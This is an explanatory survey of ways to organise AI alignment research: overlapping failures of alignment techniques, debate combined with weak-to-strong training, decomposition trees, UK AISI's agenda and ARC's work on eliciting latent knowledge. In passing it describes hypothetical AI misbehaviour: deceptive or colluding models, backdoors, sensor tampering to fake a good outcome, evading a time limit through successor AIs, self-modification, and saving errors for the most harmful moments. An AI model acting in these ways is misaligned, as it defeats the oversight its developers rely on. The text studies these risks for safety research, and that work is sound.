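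When every part of a scheme must work, a shared cause of failure instead makes the scheme more reliable than independent failures would, because some of the failures coincide. If two essential parts each fail 20% of the time, and half of each part's failures come from a shared cause that occurs 10% of the time, both parts work 71% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would work 64% of the time. Overlapping failures are therefore mainly a problem for layered schemes, and AI companies increasingly describe their safety plans in terms of layers.

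### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven alignment techniques fail under the same conditions, to find out how much protection layering them provides (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). They note that OpenAI lists this layered approach, called defence in depth, among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind has appealed to it for preventing misuse. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine would be redundant.

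The seven techniques include RLHF, debate and iterated amplification, which is the general method behind Hubinger's amplification proposals. The other four are:

- *RLAIF*, which replaces or supplements human ratings with ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor and relies on the strong model to do better than its teacher.
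- *Representation engineering*, which finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them.
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with stated uncertainty, but would not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven conditions that could affect many techniques and excluded those that threaten only one narrow family of techniques, such as debates in which falsehoods are as easy to defend as truths. They worked through all 49 combinations of technique and condition, using published results where these existed and their own reasoning elsewhere. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory.

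| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive tendencies appear early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
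| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| A model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The cheapest techniques have the most vulnerabilities in common. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven, so using all three would give a developer much less protection than three independent layers would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they are expensive. Dung and Mai expect companies to pass over these two techniques for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

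They are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. They think debate could expose early deception, which might fool representation engineering, while representation engineering avoids debate's problems with collusion, capability jumps and difficult evaluation. Both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Cost differs from the other conditions because making one layer cheap does not make the other cheaper. Nobody had yet shown that debate could be built into a leading general-purpose model, let alone alongside representation engineering.

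Some of the judgements are shaky. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. Counting it as prone to them would make one of the two most independent techniques look considerably less independent.

A yes-or-no judgement also cannot provide the correlation required for the arithmetic. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions, if each catches some deceptive models that the other misses. Estimating the overlap would require testing the techniques together on the same models. Dung and Mai cite one such test, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others on a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave). RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

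A critic of the analysis raised the different problem that a capable AI with its own goals, unlike an accident in a power station, might look for gaps in the defences. It could cause several protections to fail at once, even if their failures would normally be unrelated. Statistics from ordinary use would then underestimate the risk.

### A combination tested: debate with weak-to-strong training

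Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation both address the problem of unreliable supervision. Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgements, while weak-to-strong training tries to get good results from poor judgements. Leike discussed combining them in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). For example, a strong model might learn to tell the truth on questions that people can answer and also do so on questions they can't.

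*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early version, in which a weak model reads the closing arguments of two debaters before it labels data for a stronger student. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead used debates to train the weak model itself. Their weak model had 7 billion weights and their strong one 14 billion. The experiment had three steps:

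1. Two copies of the strong model argued for opposite answers to each question, over three turns.
2. Four copies of the weak model learned to answer the questions. Each read the transcripts of a different set of debates, and the researchers supplied the correct answers.
3. The four weak models labelled a new set of questions, and the strong model trained on the average of their labels.

The main measure was the share of the performance gap that this training recovered. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the ordinary weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers:

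share recovered = (student − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

| Task | Weak model | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Strong model, correct answers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
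| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

The combination raised accuracy on all four tasks by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The large percentages in the last column come from small gaps. On AnthropicHH, even the model trained on correct answers scored only slightly above chance, so that result provides almost no evidence about learning human preferences.

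Lang and colleagues also tested which components of the method mattered. A single weak model that had read one set of debates recovered 50% of the gap on SciQ, compared with 44% without debate and 76% for the full method. Four weak models that had all read the same debates recovered 53%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using four different sets of debates. The researchers did not test four weak models that had read no debates, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from averaging.

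Accuracy fell when debates ran longer than three turns, apparently because the models could not follow the growing transcripts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar finding with newer models, where removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. Removing parts of a composite scheme can thus be as informative as assembling one, since a simpler version may work about as well.

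In the same experiments, the benefit of combining components depended on how well they fit together. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no significant difference in two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's opinion. A grid that lists "debate" as one component would not distinguish between these five pairings.

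Both sets of experiments showed gains in accuracy on questions with known answers. According to Dung and Mai, debate and weak-to-strong training share five vulnerabilities, including collusion and dangerous generalisation. Neither set of experiments tested for these.

### The case for a hodge-podge

The "hodge-podge alignment" proposal would make recombination a research programme for thousands of engineers. They would list every known technique, write each as a separate piece of code, and record its inputs and outputs. A computer could then enumerate all the ways of connecting the techniques, and researchers would study the resulting combinations in theory and in simple test environments.

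A technique's inputs and outputs determine which others it can be combined with. An impact penalty takes a reward function and returns a new one that discourages large effects on the world. Quantilisation takes a ranking of possible actions and picks one at random from near the top, so that the AI does not always choose the most extreme option. These two are easy to combine. The AI ranks its actions by the penalised reward and picks one at random from the best 1%, while people inspect its network throughout. Combinations with incompatible inputs and outputs are ruled out automatically, much as contradictory pairs are in Zwicky's method.

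One argument for this programme is that if nobody knows which technique will work, using many at once avoids having to guess. Techniques might also work together in ways that nobody predicts, and engineers could replace a broken part without redesigning the rest, as cryptographers do. In principle, the programme also includes any single technique that works alone, because a hodge-podge can have just one component. A 2023 catalogue of alignment research described something similar as the field's de facto plan.

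Critics of the proposal replied that most alignment ideas fail on the same few hard problems. Dung and Mai later found the same pattern among techniques that take few resources to use. One critic compared the plan to building a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty reactors that don't work. Layers of protection make sense for a system that already works and needs defending against accidents, but preventing every accident would not give an AI with the wrong goals the right ones.

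Adding techniques can also do harm. The proposal's author expected that it would usually make an AI safer but less capable, so a large enough combination would be safe but useless. The author also gave an example in which it makes an AI less safe. Interpretability tools let people read an AI's internal state, and some tools for correcting an AI let people change it. An AI that gained access to both could use them to modify itself. This example counts against one supporter's hope that a well-built combination keeps every safety guarantee of its parts.

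### What recombination cannot reach

Even a thorough search through combinations of known alignment techniques can miss every approach that needs a new technique. Mathematicians describe a similar limit using the span of a set of elements, which is everything that can be made by combining them. For example, two arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper can combine to reach any point on the sheet, provided they don't lie along the same line, but they can't reach a point above it.

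Hubinger later added a note to the online version of his list naming two newer proposals, "imitative generalization" and "AI safety via market making". Neither is in the grid of 12 cells or the larger one of 28. In market making, a single debater tries to produce arguments that will change another model's answer to a question. This is a different training technique and would need its own row. Lang and colleagues tried a simple version of market making in place of debate. It recovered between 30% and 47% of the gap, and on every task it recovered less than their full method did.

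The limit of recombination depends on how finely the searcher divides existing techniques. Market making looks like a recombination if the components are an arguer, a listener and a measure of changed belief, but it looks new if "debate" is a single component. Someone must first have the new idea of dividing debate this way. Smaller parts also create many more combinations to reject. Twenty components have more than a million possible subsets, before counting the different ways of connecting them.

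A list of failure conditions can at least show where combining existing techniques is not enough. Six of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so combining those six does not reliably protect against it. The seventh, Scientist AI, avoids the problem by giving up on training a goal-directed system to behave well, an approach that recombining the other six would not have produced.

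## Trees that sort approaches by the subproblem they address

A *decomposition tree* divides alignment into subproblems, divides those into smaller ones, and attaches known approaches to the smallest. Because it starts from the problem rather than from existing approaches, as lists and grids do, it can include subproblems that nobody has proposed an approach to yet.

### How a decomposition tree works

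The whole problem is the root of the tree, and each subproblem is a node. The subproblems that make up a node are its children, and a node without children is a leaf. To solve an AND node, researchers have to solve all of its children, but to solve an OR node they need to solve only one.

Most of Hubinger's eleven proposals fit a small tree of this kind. The root is an AND node with two children, outer alignment and inner alignment. Each child is an OR node, because developers need only one training target that works and one check that works. The tree therefore has nine leaves, six targets and three checks, instead of the grid's 18 pairs. It also shows where new ideas would help, since a seventh target makes no difference if all three checks fail.

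The tree is smaller than the grid because it assumes that any training target works with any check. Debate may be incompatible with relaxed adversarial training, but the tree can't show that.

A leaf with no approach attached marks a gap. The gap is serious under an AND node, because the parent stays unsolved until someone fills it, but under an OR node it is only an untried option. Both readings assume that the children cover everything the parent requires or allows. If an AND node is missing a necessary child, researchers could solve everything on the diagram and still fail. If an OR node is missing a possible child, they could rule out every listed option and wrongly conclude that the parent has no solution.

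A leaf labelled "everything else" makes any list exhaustive, but nobody can tell how much it contains. Sometimes logic gives a better division that needs no such leaf. For example, an AI does deliberate harm only if it attempts a harmful act and the attempt succeeds. Preventing deliberate harm is therefore an OR node whose only children are preventing the attempts and making them fail.

### Christiano's tree

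Paul Christiano presented a larger tree in "Current work in AI alignment", a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference. His short post *AI alignment landscape* reproduces it as a single diagram. The root is the goal of making AI go well, which is broader than alignment. Christiano did not label the nodes AND or OR, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Node | Children | How the children combine |
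|---|---|---|
| Make AI go well | Make AI competent; make AI aligned; cope with AI's impacts | Roughly AND |
| Make AI aligned | Reduce the alignment tax; pay the alignment tax | Trade-off |
| Reduce the alignment tax | Improve algorithms that are easy to align; find ways to align the others | OR |
| Find ways to align an algorithm | Learning; planning; deduction | AND, for each kind that a system uses |
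| Align learning | Outer alignment; inner alignment | AND |
| Outer alignment | Learn from a teacher; go beyond the teacher | Depends on how hard the task is |
| Inner alignment | Adversarial training; transparency; verification | OR, or layers of protection |

Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what people want. An aligned AI can still misunderstand them or make mistakes, which he treats as failures of competence rather than alignment. Rohin Shah agreed with this division in a comment on the post. He argued that an AI with the right motives would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions, which makes flaws in its abilities less dangerous.

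The *alignment tax* is the extra cost of building an aligned AI rather than an unaligned one. Technical research can reduce this cost, while laws and agreements can get companies to pay it. Progress on either branch reduces how much the other has to achieve, so the two form neither an AND node nor an OR node. Many companies might pay voluntarily if alignment added 5% to the cost of a model, but if it doubled the cost, they would probably need a rule that also applied to their competitors.

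Christiano subdivided the outer alignment branch the most. A model can learn from a teacher by imitation or feedback as long as the teacher understands the task. For harder tasks, he said developers could hope that the model extends what it learned on easy cases, infer the preferences behind the teacher's imperfect behaviour, or build a better teacher. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all belong to the last option, so Hubinger's seven recursive proposals would share one leaf of the tree. Weak-to-strong generalisation fits the first option, although researchers proposed it four years after the talk.

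Christiano highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time and gave much less detail in the rest of the tree. He mostly set aside competence, AI's impacts, and the alignment of planning and deduction. Shah was unsure whether even the upper levels would make sense for an AI based on a powerful deductive algorithm. That doubt matters less for today's leading models, which plan and deduce within a trained network. The tree also has a place for the fundamentally different kinds of AI that Hubinger's list excluded. They fall under improving algorithms that are easy to align, but that box does not describe such an algorithm.

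### The Alignment Game Tree

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used another kind of tree in 2022 to train newcomers in the MATS programme. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account, gives the rules. Groups of two or three worked in a shared document. One person listed as many alignment proposals as possible, and the others wrote ways to break each one beneath it. The proposer could then add patches, which the critics could also attack. Wentworth told them to aim for breadth over depth.

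This is an AND/OR tree in which the two kinds of node alternate. A proposal must survive every failure the critics describe, so its failures form an AND node. One working patch is enough to fix a failure, so the patches form an OR node.

A surviving worksheet, *Alignment Game Tree*, contains seven proposals. One is to give an AI a narrow task, limited resources and a five-minute timer, so that it can't have much effect on the world. The critic replied that the AI could delegate the job to another five-minute AI, which could do the same in an endless chain, or to an AI with no time limit.

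The group listed three kinds of patch. The first was to limit or ban successors, which would require an exact definition of a successor. The second was to restrict the AI's computing power by isolating it. The third was to make the AI truly value doing the task in only five minutes, so that using helpers would score worse by its own standards. The critic answered that developers would have to define "cares about doing it in 5min" rigorously, and asked whether this was just as hard as aligning the AI.

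If the critic was right, that patch leads back to the root, because it replaces the alignment problem with an equally hard one. But the proposal as a whole has not been refuted, because the patches are alternatives and nobody in the group objected to the one about computing power. A critic could have pointed out that an AI might find more computing power outside its box, and the proposer would then have looked for a better box.

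Another branch of the worksheet starts from a version of amplification in which groups repeatedly supervise an AI slightly smarter than any of their members. A critic asked what would happen if the AI's abilities suddenly improved and alignment did not keep up. The group accepted that this would break the method and continued on the assumption that progress would be slow. A second objection was that the AI's values might drift a little at each step, too slowly for anyone to notice. The proposer suggested that an AI close to the right values might resist drifting away from them, and the critic asked how anyone could know that. Each patch in this branch adds an assumption about the world, so the patched method covers fewer situations than the original.

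An unanswered proposal counts as a success under the rules, but the group may only have run out of time. The idea of using interpretability to find networks with bad goals and discard them has nothing below it except an empty bullet point. The workshops usually lasted about an hour, and the participant found that doing the exercise quickly required knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart.

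Four weeks later, the participants repeated the exercise and looked for failures that recurred across proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints", by analogy with a rope pulled tight enough to limit movement, and he thinks researchers have to tackle them directly. In the surviving worksheet, critics of four of the seven proposals asked some version of how anyone would know that the AI had the right goals. Checking an AI's goals is therefore a shared subproblem, much as interpretability was in Hubinger's comparison, even though nobody put it near the root.

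Before the second round, however, Wentworth had asked participants to look at a well-known list of reasons alignment might fail and at posts from his series criticising popular strategies, so groups that found the same obstacles may partly have been remembering them.

### Soares's "hard bits"

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought he already knew one taut constraint. He argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. The same lessons about accurate and useful thinking apply to many different tasks, so training pulls a system towards general ability, but nothing pulls it as strongly towards the goals its designers chose. He predicted that at some point there will be a "sharp left turn", when the AI becomes able to do far more than it was trained for and the habits that had made it seem safe stop working.

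His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more genes, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these drives helped them do so. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

In a second post, Soares sorted current plans by whether they address this problem:

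| Soares's assessment | Plans |
|---|---|
| Attack part of the problem | About three lines of research supported by MIRI |
| Could help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations | Wentworth's work on concepts that different minds might share; perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Could make AI slightly safer if other research solved the problem | Current interpretability; teaching AI to extend concepts to new situations |
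| Assume the problem away or try to avoid it | At least nine plans, including truthful AI, ELK, dividing AI into narrow services, and political agreements |

*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes developing AI systems that do not state falsehoods, along with standards and institutions to hold them to this. Soares compared it to building an AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to make an AI keep that goal through a sharp left turn, and he considers truth much harder to specify than diamond. A plan that relies on the AI being truthful therefore still requires solving the hard problem.

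Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part. He gave two other reasons for it. Institutions that promote truthful AI could leave society better prepared for later challenges, including alignment. The work could also attract people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment, and some of what they learned might carry over. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing a different problem, but not for missing the point. He also said he could not see the hard part clearly and worried that attacking it too early would produce irrelevant work.

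Soares had warned readers that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans. He also called a solution to the sharp left turn necessary but not sufficient, which makes it one child of an AND node, so progress on the other children cannot make up for leaving it unsolved. But some of the researchers he discussed thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. If they are right, the node is unnecessary. Others wanted a concrete example of how an AI might gain abilities in a way that would defeat a particular method. Without one, it is hard to judge whether any proposal solves the problem.

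A plan's place on the tree can depend on the root. An agreement between AI companies not to cut corners on safety would help pay the alignment tax in Christiano's tree. Soares counts such agreements as a way of avoiding the problem, because they might give people more time but would not provide a method that works. If the root is alignment in the narrow sense, the agreement isn't on the tree. Someone using Christiano's root could therefore notice a shortage of policy work that someone using Soares's would miss, and someone using Soares's root could notice a shortage of methods that survive a sudden jump in ability that someone using Christiano's would miss.

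### The Alignment Project agenda

The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, breaks proposals down in order to find work for specialists from other fields. Its alignment team explained the method in May 2025. The team takes a promising proposal and sketches a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, then looks for claims that nobody can yet support. For a system trained through debate, the developer would have to defend four claims:

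1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the players are good enough.
3. The system will behave similarly once people start using it.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

These four claims form an AND node, since the argument fails if any of them is false.

In August 2025 the institute published a wider agenda for the Alignment Project, its research fund. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, Hilton (2025) describes a deliberate focus on areas that the field underrates. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects should address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (AI control) or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. This is a logical division, because deliberate harm requires both an attempt and its success.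 Harm that an AI causes by mistake falls outside it and would belong to the competence branch of Christiano's tree.

Below these two questions, the agenda groups research by academic discipline so that specialists can find problems suited to them. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a Canadian call for proposals, lists all eleven areas, from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science and interpretability. At this level the agenda is no longer a strict decomposition. Disciplines are neither alternatives nor separate requirements, so an empty area would not show which part of alignment was missing.

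The individual questions are more informative. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* separates questions that build on existing research from those on which the institute knew of no earlier work. The table shows how many numbered questions are of each kind and gives a plain-language example of the second kind.

| Topic | Existing research | No known earlier work | Example with no known earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
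| Training dynamics | 6 | 3 | Can developers detect when training starts to give a model goals of its own? |
| Generalisation | 4 | 3 | How quickly do models forget safety rules during further training? |
| Oversight and learning from preferences | 5 | 5 | What does a model actually learn from methods such as debate? |
| Worst-case robustness | 3 | 4 | How much harm could an attacker of a given strength cause through a model's mistakes? |
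| Training data | 4 | 2 | Can developers start from the behaviour they want and work out which data would produce it? |
| Wrong objectives and cheating | 3 | 4 | Can a test catch a model that reinforces its own cheating faster than people can respond? |
| Learning after release | 4 | 3 | Does an AI with long-term memory become less reliable after long use? |
| Inner alignment and agent foundations | 3 | 3 | What mathematics describes an agent that is part of its environment and can be changed by it? |

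Of the 59 questions, 27 have no known earlier work. Some are narrow enough for a single paper, while the one about agents could occupy a whole field, so the counts are a poor guide to how much work remains. Researchers may also have answered some of them since August 2025.

The counts do not measure neglect either. Oversight has the most new questions, yet it is the area that UK AISI's researchers know best. UK AISI explains that some areas have more detail because its teams or collaborators had worked on them, and gives the many questions about debate as an example. People who study a subproblem closely find more subproblems inside it, so an area that nobody has studied may appear as a single line.

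UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists no subproblems under its last heading, which covers new paradigms, meaning other ways of building advanced AI that would credibly reduce the risk from misaligned systems. It gives only a reason for the research and some suggested reading. This may be the largest gap in the agenda, and the decomposition does not help fill it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for reducing severe risks, leaves out agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent should believe, want and do) and the science of how deep learning generalises. DeepMind describes such areas as typically not mature enough to rely on, though it welcomes future work on them. AISI lists both as research to fund. The two may differ because DeepMind wants methods it can use soon, while AISI wants to fill gaps in research.

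### Whether the solutions fit together

Dividing a problem is useful only if the solutions can later be combined. AISI describes most of its open questions as modular, meaning people can work on them independently. It also warns that dependencies between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot.

Its safety case for debate contains at least two such dependencies. The institute focuses on a version in which one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true. The mathematical proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, and AISI suspects that this is unavoidable. A theorem could therefore establish claim 2, that the game rewards correct answers, for players so good that no real training run could produce them, in which case claim 1 would fail.

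The other dependency concerns errors. If a theorem guarantees correct answers 99.9% of the time, a thousand answers in a million would still be wrong. Developers might limit the damage from random errors by averaging over many answers, but a capable AI could save its errors for the occasions when they would do the most harm. Claim 4, that being right most of the time is enough, might therefore hold only if the errors are random, even though the guarantee is the same in both cases.

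Some approaches belong on several branches. Debate appears in the complexity theory area as a question about proofs. In UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it is a question about incentives, such as whether an AI that knows it is in training would debate differently to avoid being modified. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers how people's biases affect their judgements of AI, and whether small changes to a debate would lead human judges to very different conclusions. The institute knew of no earlier work on the last question. Success in one area could be worthless without success in the others, but separate teams might each regard their own part as complete.

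Some individual questions also appear in more than one branch. "Eliciting bad contexts" means using information inside a model to find situations in which it would behave badly. Two questions about this problem appear almost word for word under both learning theory and complexity theory, so anyone counting leaves across the whole agenda would count them twice. A network in which a subproblem can have several parents would represent the research more accurately than a tree, but it would be harder to read.

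One commenter on AISI's agenda pointed out that it starts from the question of what would make debate work. Starting from human feedback, or from AI that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would divide the problem differently. The commenter did not expect debate to succeed but was glad that solving many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. Finding the situations in which a model would misbehave is important for almost any alignment method, although working out how much computing power the estimator needs is useful only if developers use this kind of debate.

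## The builder–breaker search for honest reporting: ARC's ELK report, 2021

The groups who filled in Wentworth's game trees worked for about an hour at a time and left some objections unanswered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's non-profit research organisation, used similar rules for a longer search on one subproblem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means training an AI to report things it knows that its overseers can't observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu work through nine ways of doing this. For each they give a *counterexample*, a possible but not necessarily likely situation in which the method gives a clearly bad result.

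### The SmartVault

The ELK report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts that can stop a thief if someone operates them in the right combination. The owner can watch the video but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI to do it.

This AI is built around a *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, and another model learns to copy their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video rates highest, so nobody has to understand the actions.

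But some action sequences would swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always showed a diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search would choose those actions. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable AI could find ways around them.

To predict the video after a swap, however, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room and the reporter answers no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works.

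ARC hoped ELK would be useful well beyond the diamond-guarding example. If people could learn what an AI knew about the consequences of its actions, they could reward outcomes that were actually good rather than ones that only looked good. ARC had a rough plan for solving outer alignment this way, and thought that solving ELK was much of the difficulty.

### Two reporters with the same training score

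The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations so simple that people are sure of the answer. In these situations, a weak AI operates the vault, people can easily see any tampering, and they label what happened. With luck, a reporter that learns to answer these questions honestly will also answer harder ones honestly.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Calculating the probabilities of some nodes' values from the known values of others is called inference. The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, but with different nodes. Theirs might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's has a node for what is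 at each point in space.

Training could then produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into human terms. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which human category that location belongs to. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator | Appears in training? |
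|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No | Yes |
| The AI swaps it for a fake that no person could detect | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score, and nobody can say which one gradient descent (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) will find. For the same reason, the agent in CoinRun learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Labelling mistakes would make matters worse, because the human simulator copies them and scores higher than the honest reporter. For most of the search, the ELK report assumes that the labels contain no errors.

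### The rules of the game

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail, such as a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
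5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find another strategy.

The breaker must establish three things about the trained model: that it understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The fake diamond example meets all three conditions. A model that can predict how people use the word "diamond" understands the question, the diamond is plainly gone, and the model could not have predicted the video without taking the swap into account. These conditions let the players avoid arguing about borderline cases or what it means for a machine to know something. ARC had no formal definition of knowledge and hoped not to need one as long as every strategy still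 failed in clear cases.

ARC also applies a *worst-case standard*, which rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, even an improbable one. A predictor could work at least partly like a single tidy Bayes net, so a strategy has to handle that case even though real networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues add that it would be strange for a method to handle a messy real network but fail on something so simple.

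ARC set a worst-case standard mainly because it feared running out of time. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no chance to develop another. ARC also thought a worst-case solution might be easier to find than a practical one, because it could test ideas on simple imaginary examples without waiting for experiments.

### Changing the training data

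The easy questions failed because every label recorded what an observer would conclude from the video. The builder next proposed getting labels from someone who knew more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and then says what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives right ones.

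The breaker replied with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes training because the operator's tricks never go beyond human understanding, but it would miss a trick based on physics that people don't know, such as a way of corrupting computer memory under conditions that look harmless.

The builder then tried to improve human understanding. AI assistants, trained through methods such as debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, would do scientific research and explain the results to the operator. Christiano and colleagues assumed, generously, that all these methods work as intended. The breaker objected that science might still need more computing power than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent can find whatever improves the predictor's predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it, while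 science advances through changes that people understand. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

This objection matters because ARC requires a solution that uses only a little more computation than training the unsafe system. Within that budget, the assisted humans might know less than the predictor. A reporter that simulated them would do well in training and then miss any trick that relied on knowledge they lacked.

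Gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, so perhaps people could use it too. *Imitative generalization* searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The person then uses the improved model to operate the vault and label the results. The search can use as much computation as training the predictor does, so it might close the gap.

But the model that predicts best might have no nodes for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. A person using it could predict the video accurately without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

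### The problem that remained

ARC calls this remaining problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world, and the task is to match the AI's ontology to the human one. One might describe the world as solid objects and the other as atoms. An AI might also predict events from patterns in whole societies without representing any individual's beliefs. ARC worried most about messier mismatches that fit neither example.

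The counterexample left some room for hope. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our own universe. Discovering the code might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it could watch it run and might recognise everyday objects in it much sooner. They wanted a procedure for finding the right match between the code and those objects, but the obvious one, training a reporter on labelled examples, could produce the human simulator again.

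Besides ruling out strategies, the game had now produced a subproblem, ontology identification, which came from asking why imitative generalization failed. A decomposition tree, by contrast, can only include subproblems that someone has already thought of. Ontology identification was a special case of ELK, since a real predictor might also contain learned processes with goals of their own. ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

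The game can also rule out many approaches at once, because the breaker first attacks a whole category. The builder may start with a loose idea, such as labelling only the cases that people are sure about, and the breaker looks for a case that defeats every version of it. If that is too hard, the builder adds details, which give the breaker a more specific target. The cost objection applies to debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling whatever their details, so it covers the training methods in seven of Hubinger's eleven proposals. Those methods may still be useful, but they don't solve ELK in the worst case.

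This saves a lot of work if the counterexample covers the whole category. As a safeguard, ARC requires players to be able to make any strategy or counterexample more precise on request, much as a mathematician can fill in the steps of an informal proof.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

After these failures, ARC concluded that better data would not be enough. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator.

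The theorem does not depend on ARC's hardest case, since Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. It also does not give the probability that an agent trained with perfect feedback will be dishonest. It leaves one approach open, which is to give the training method a basis for choosing between reporters that give the same answers.

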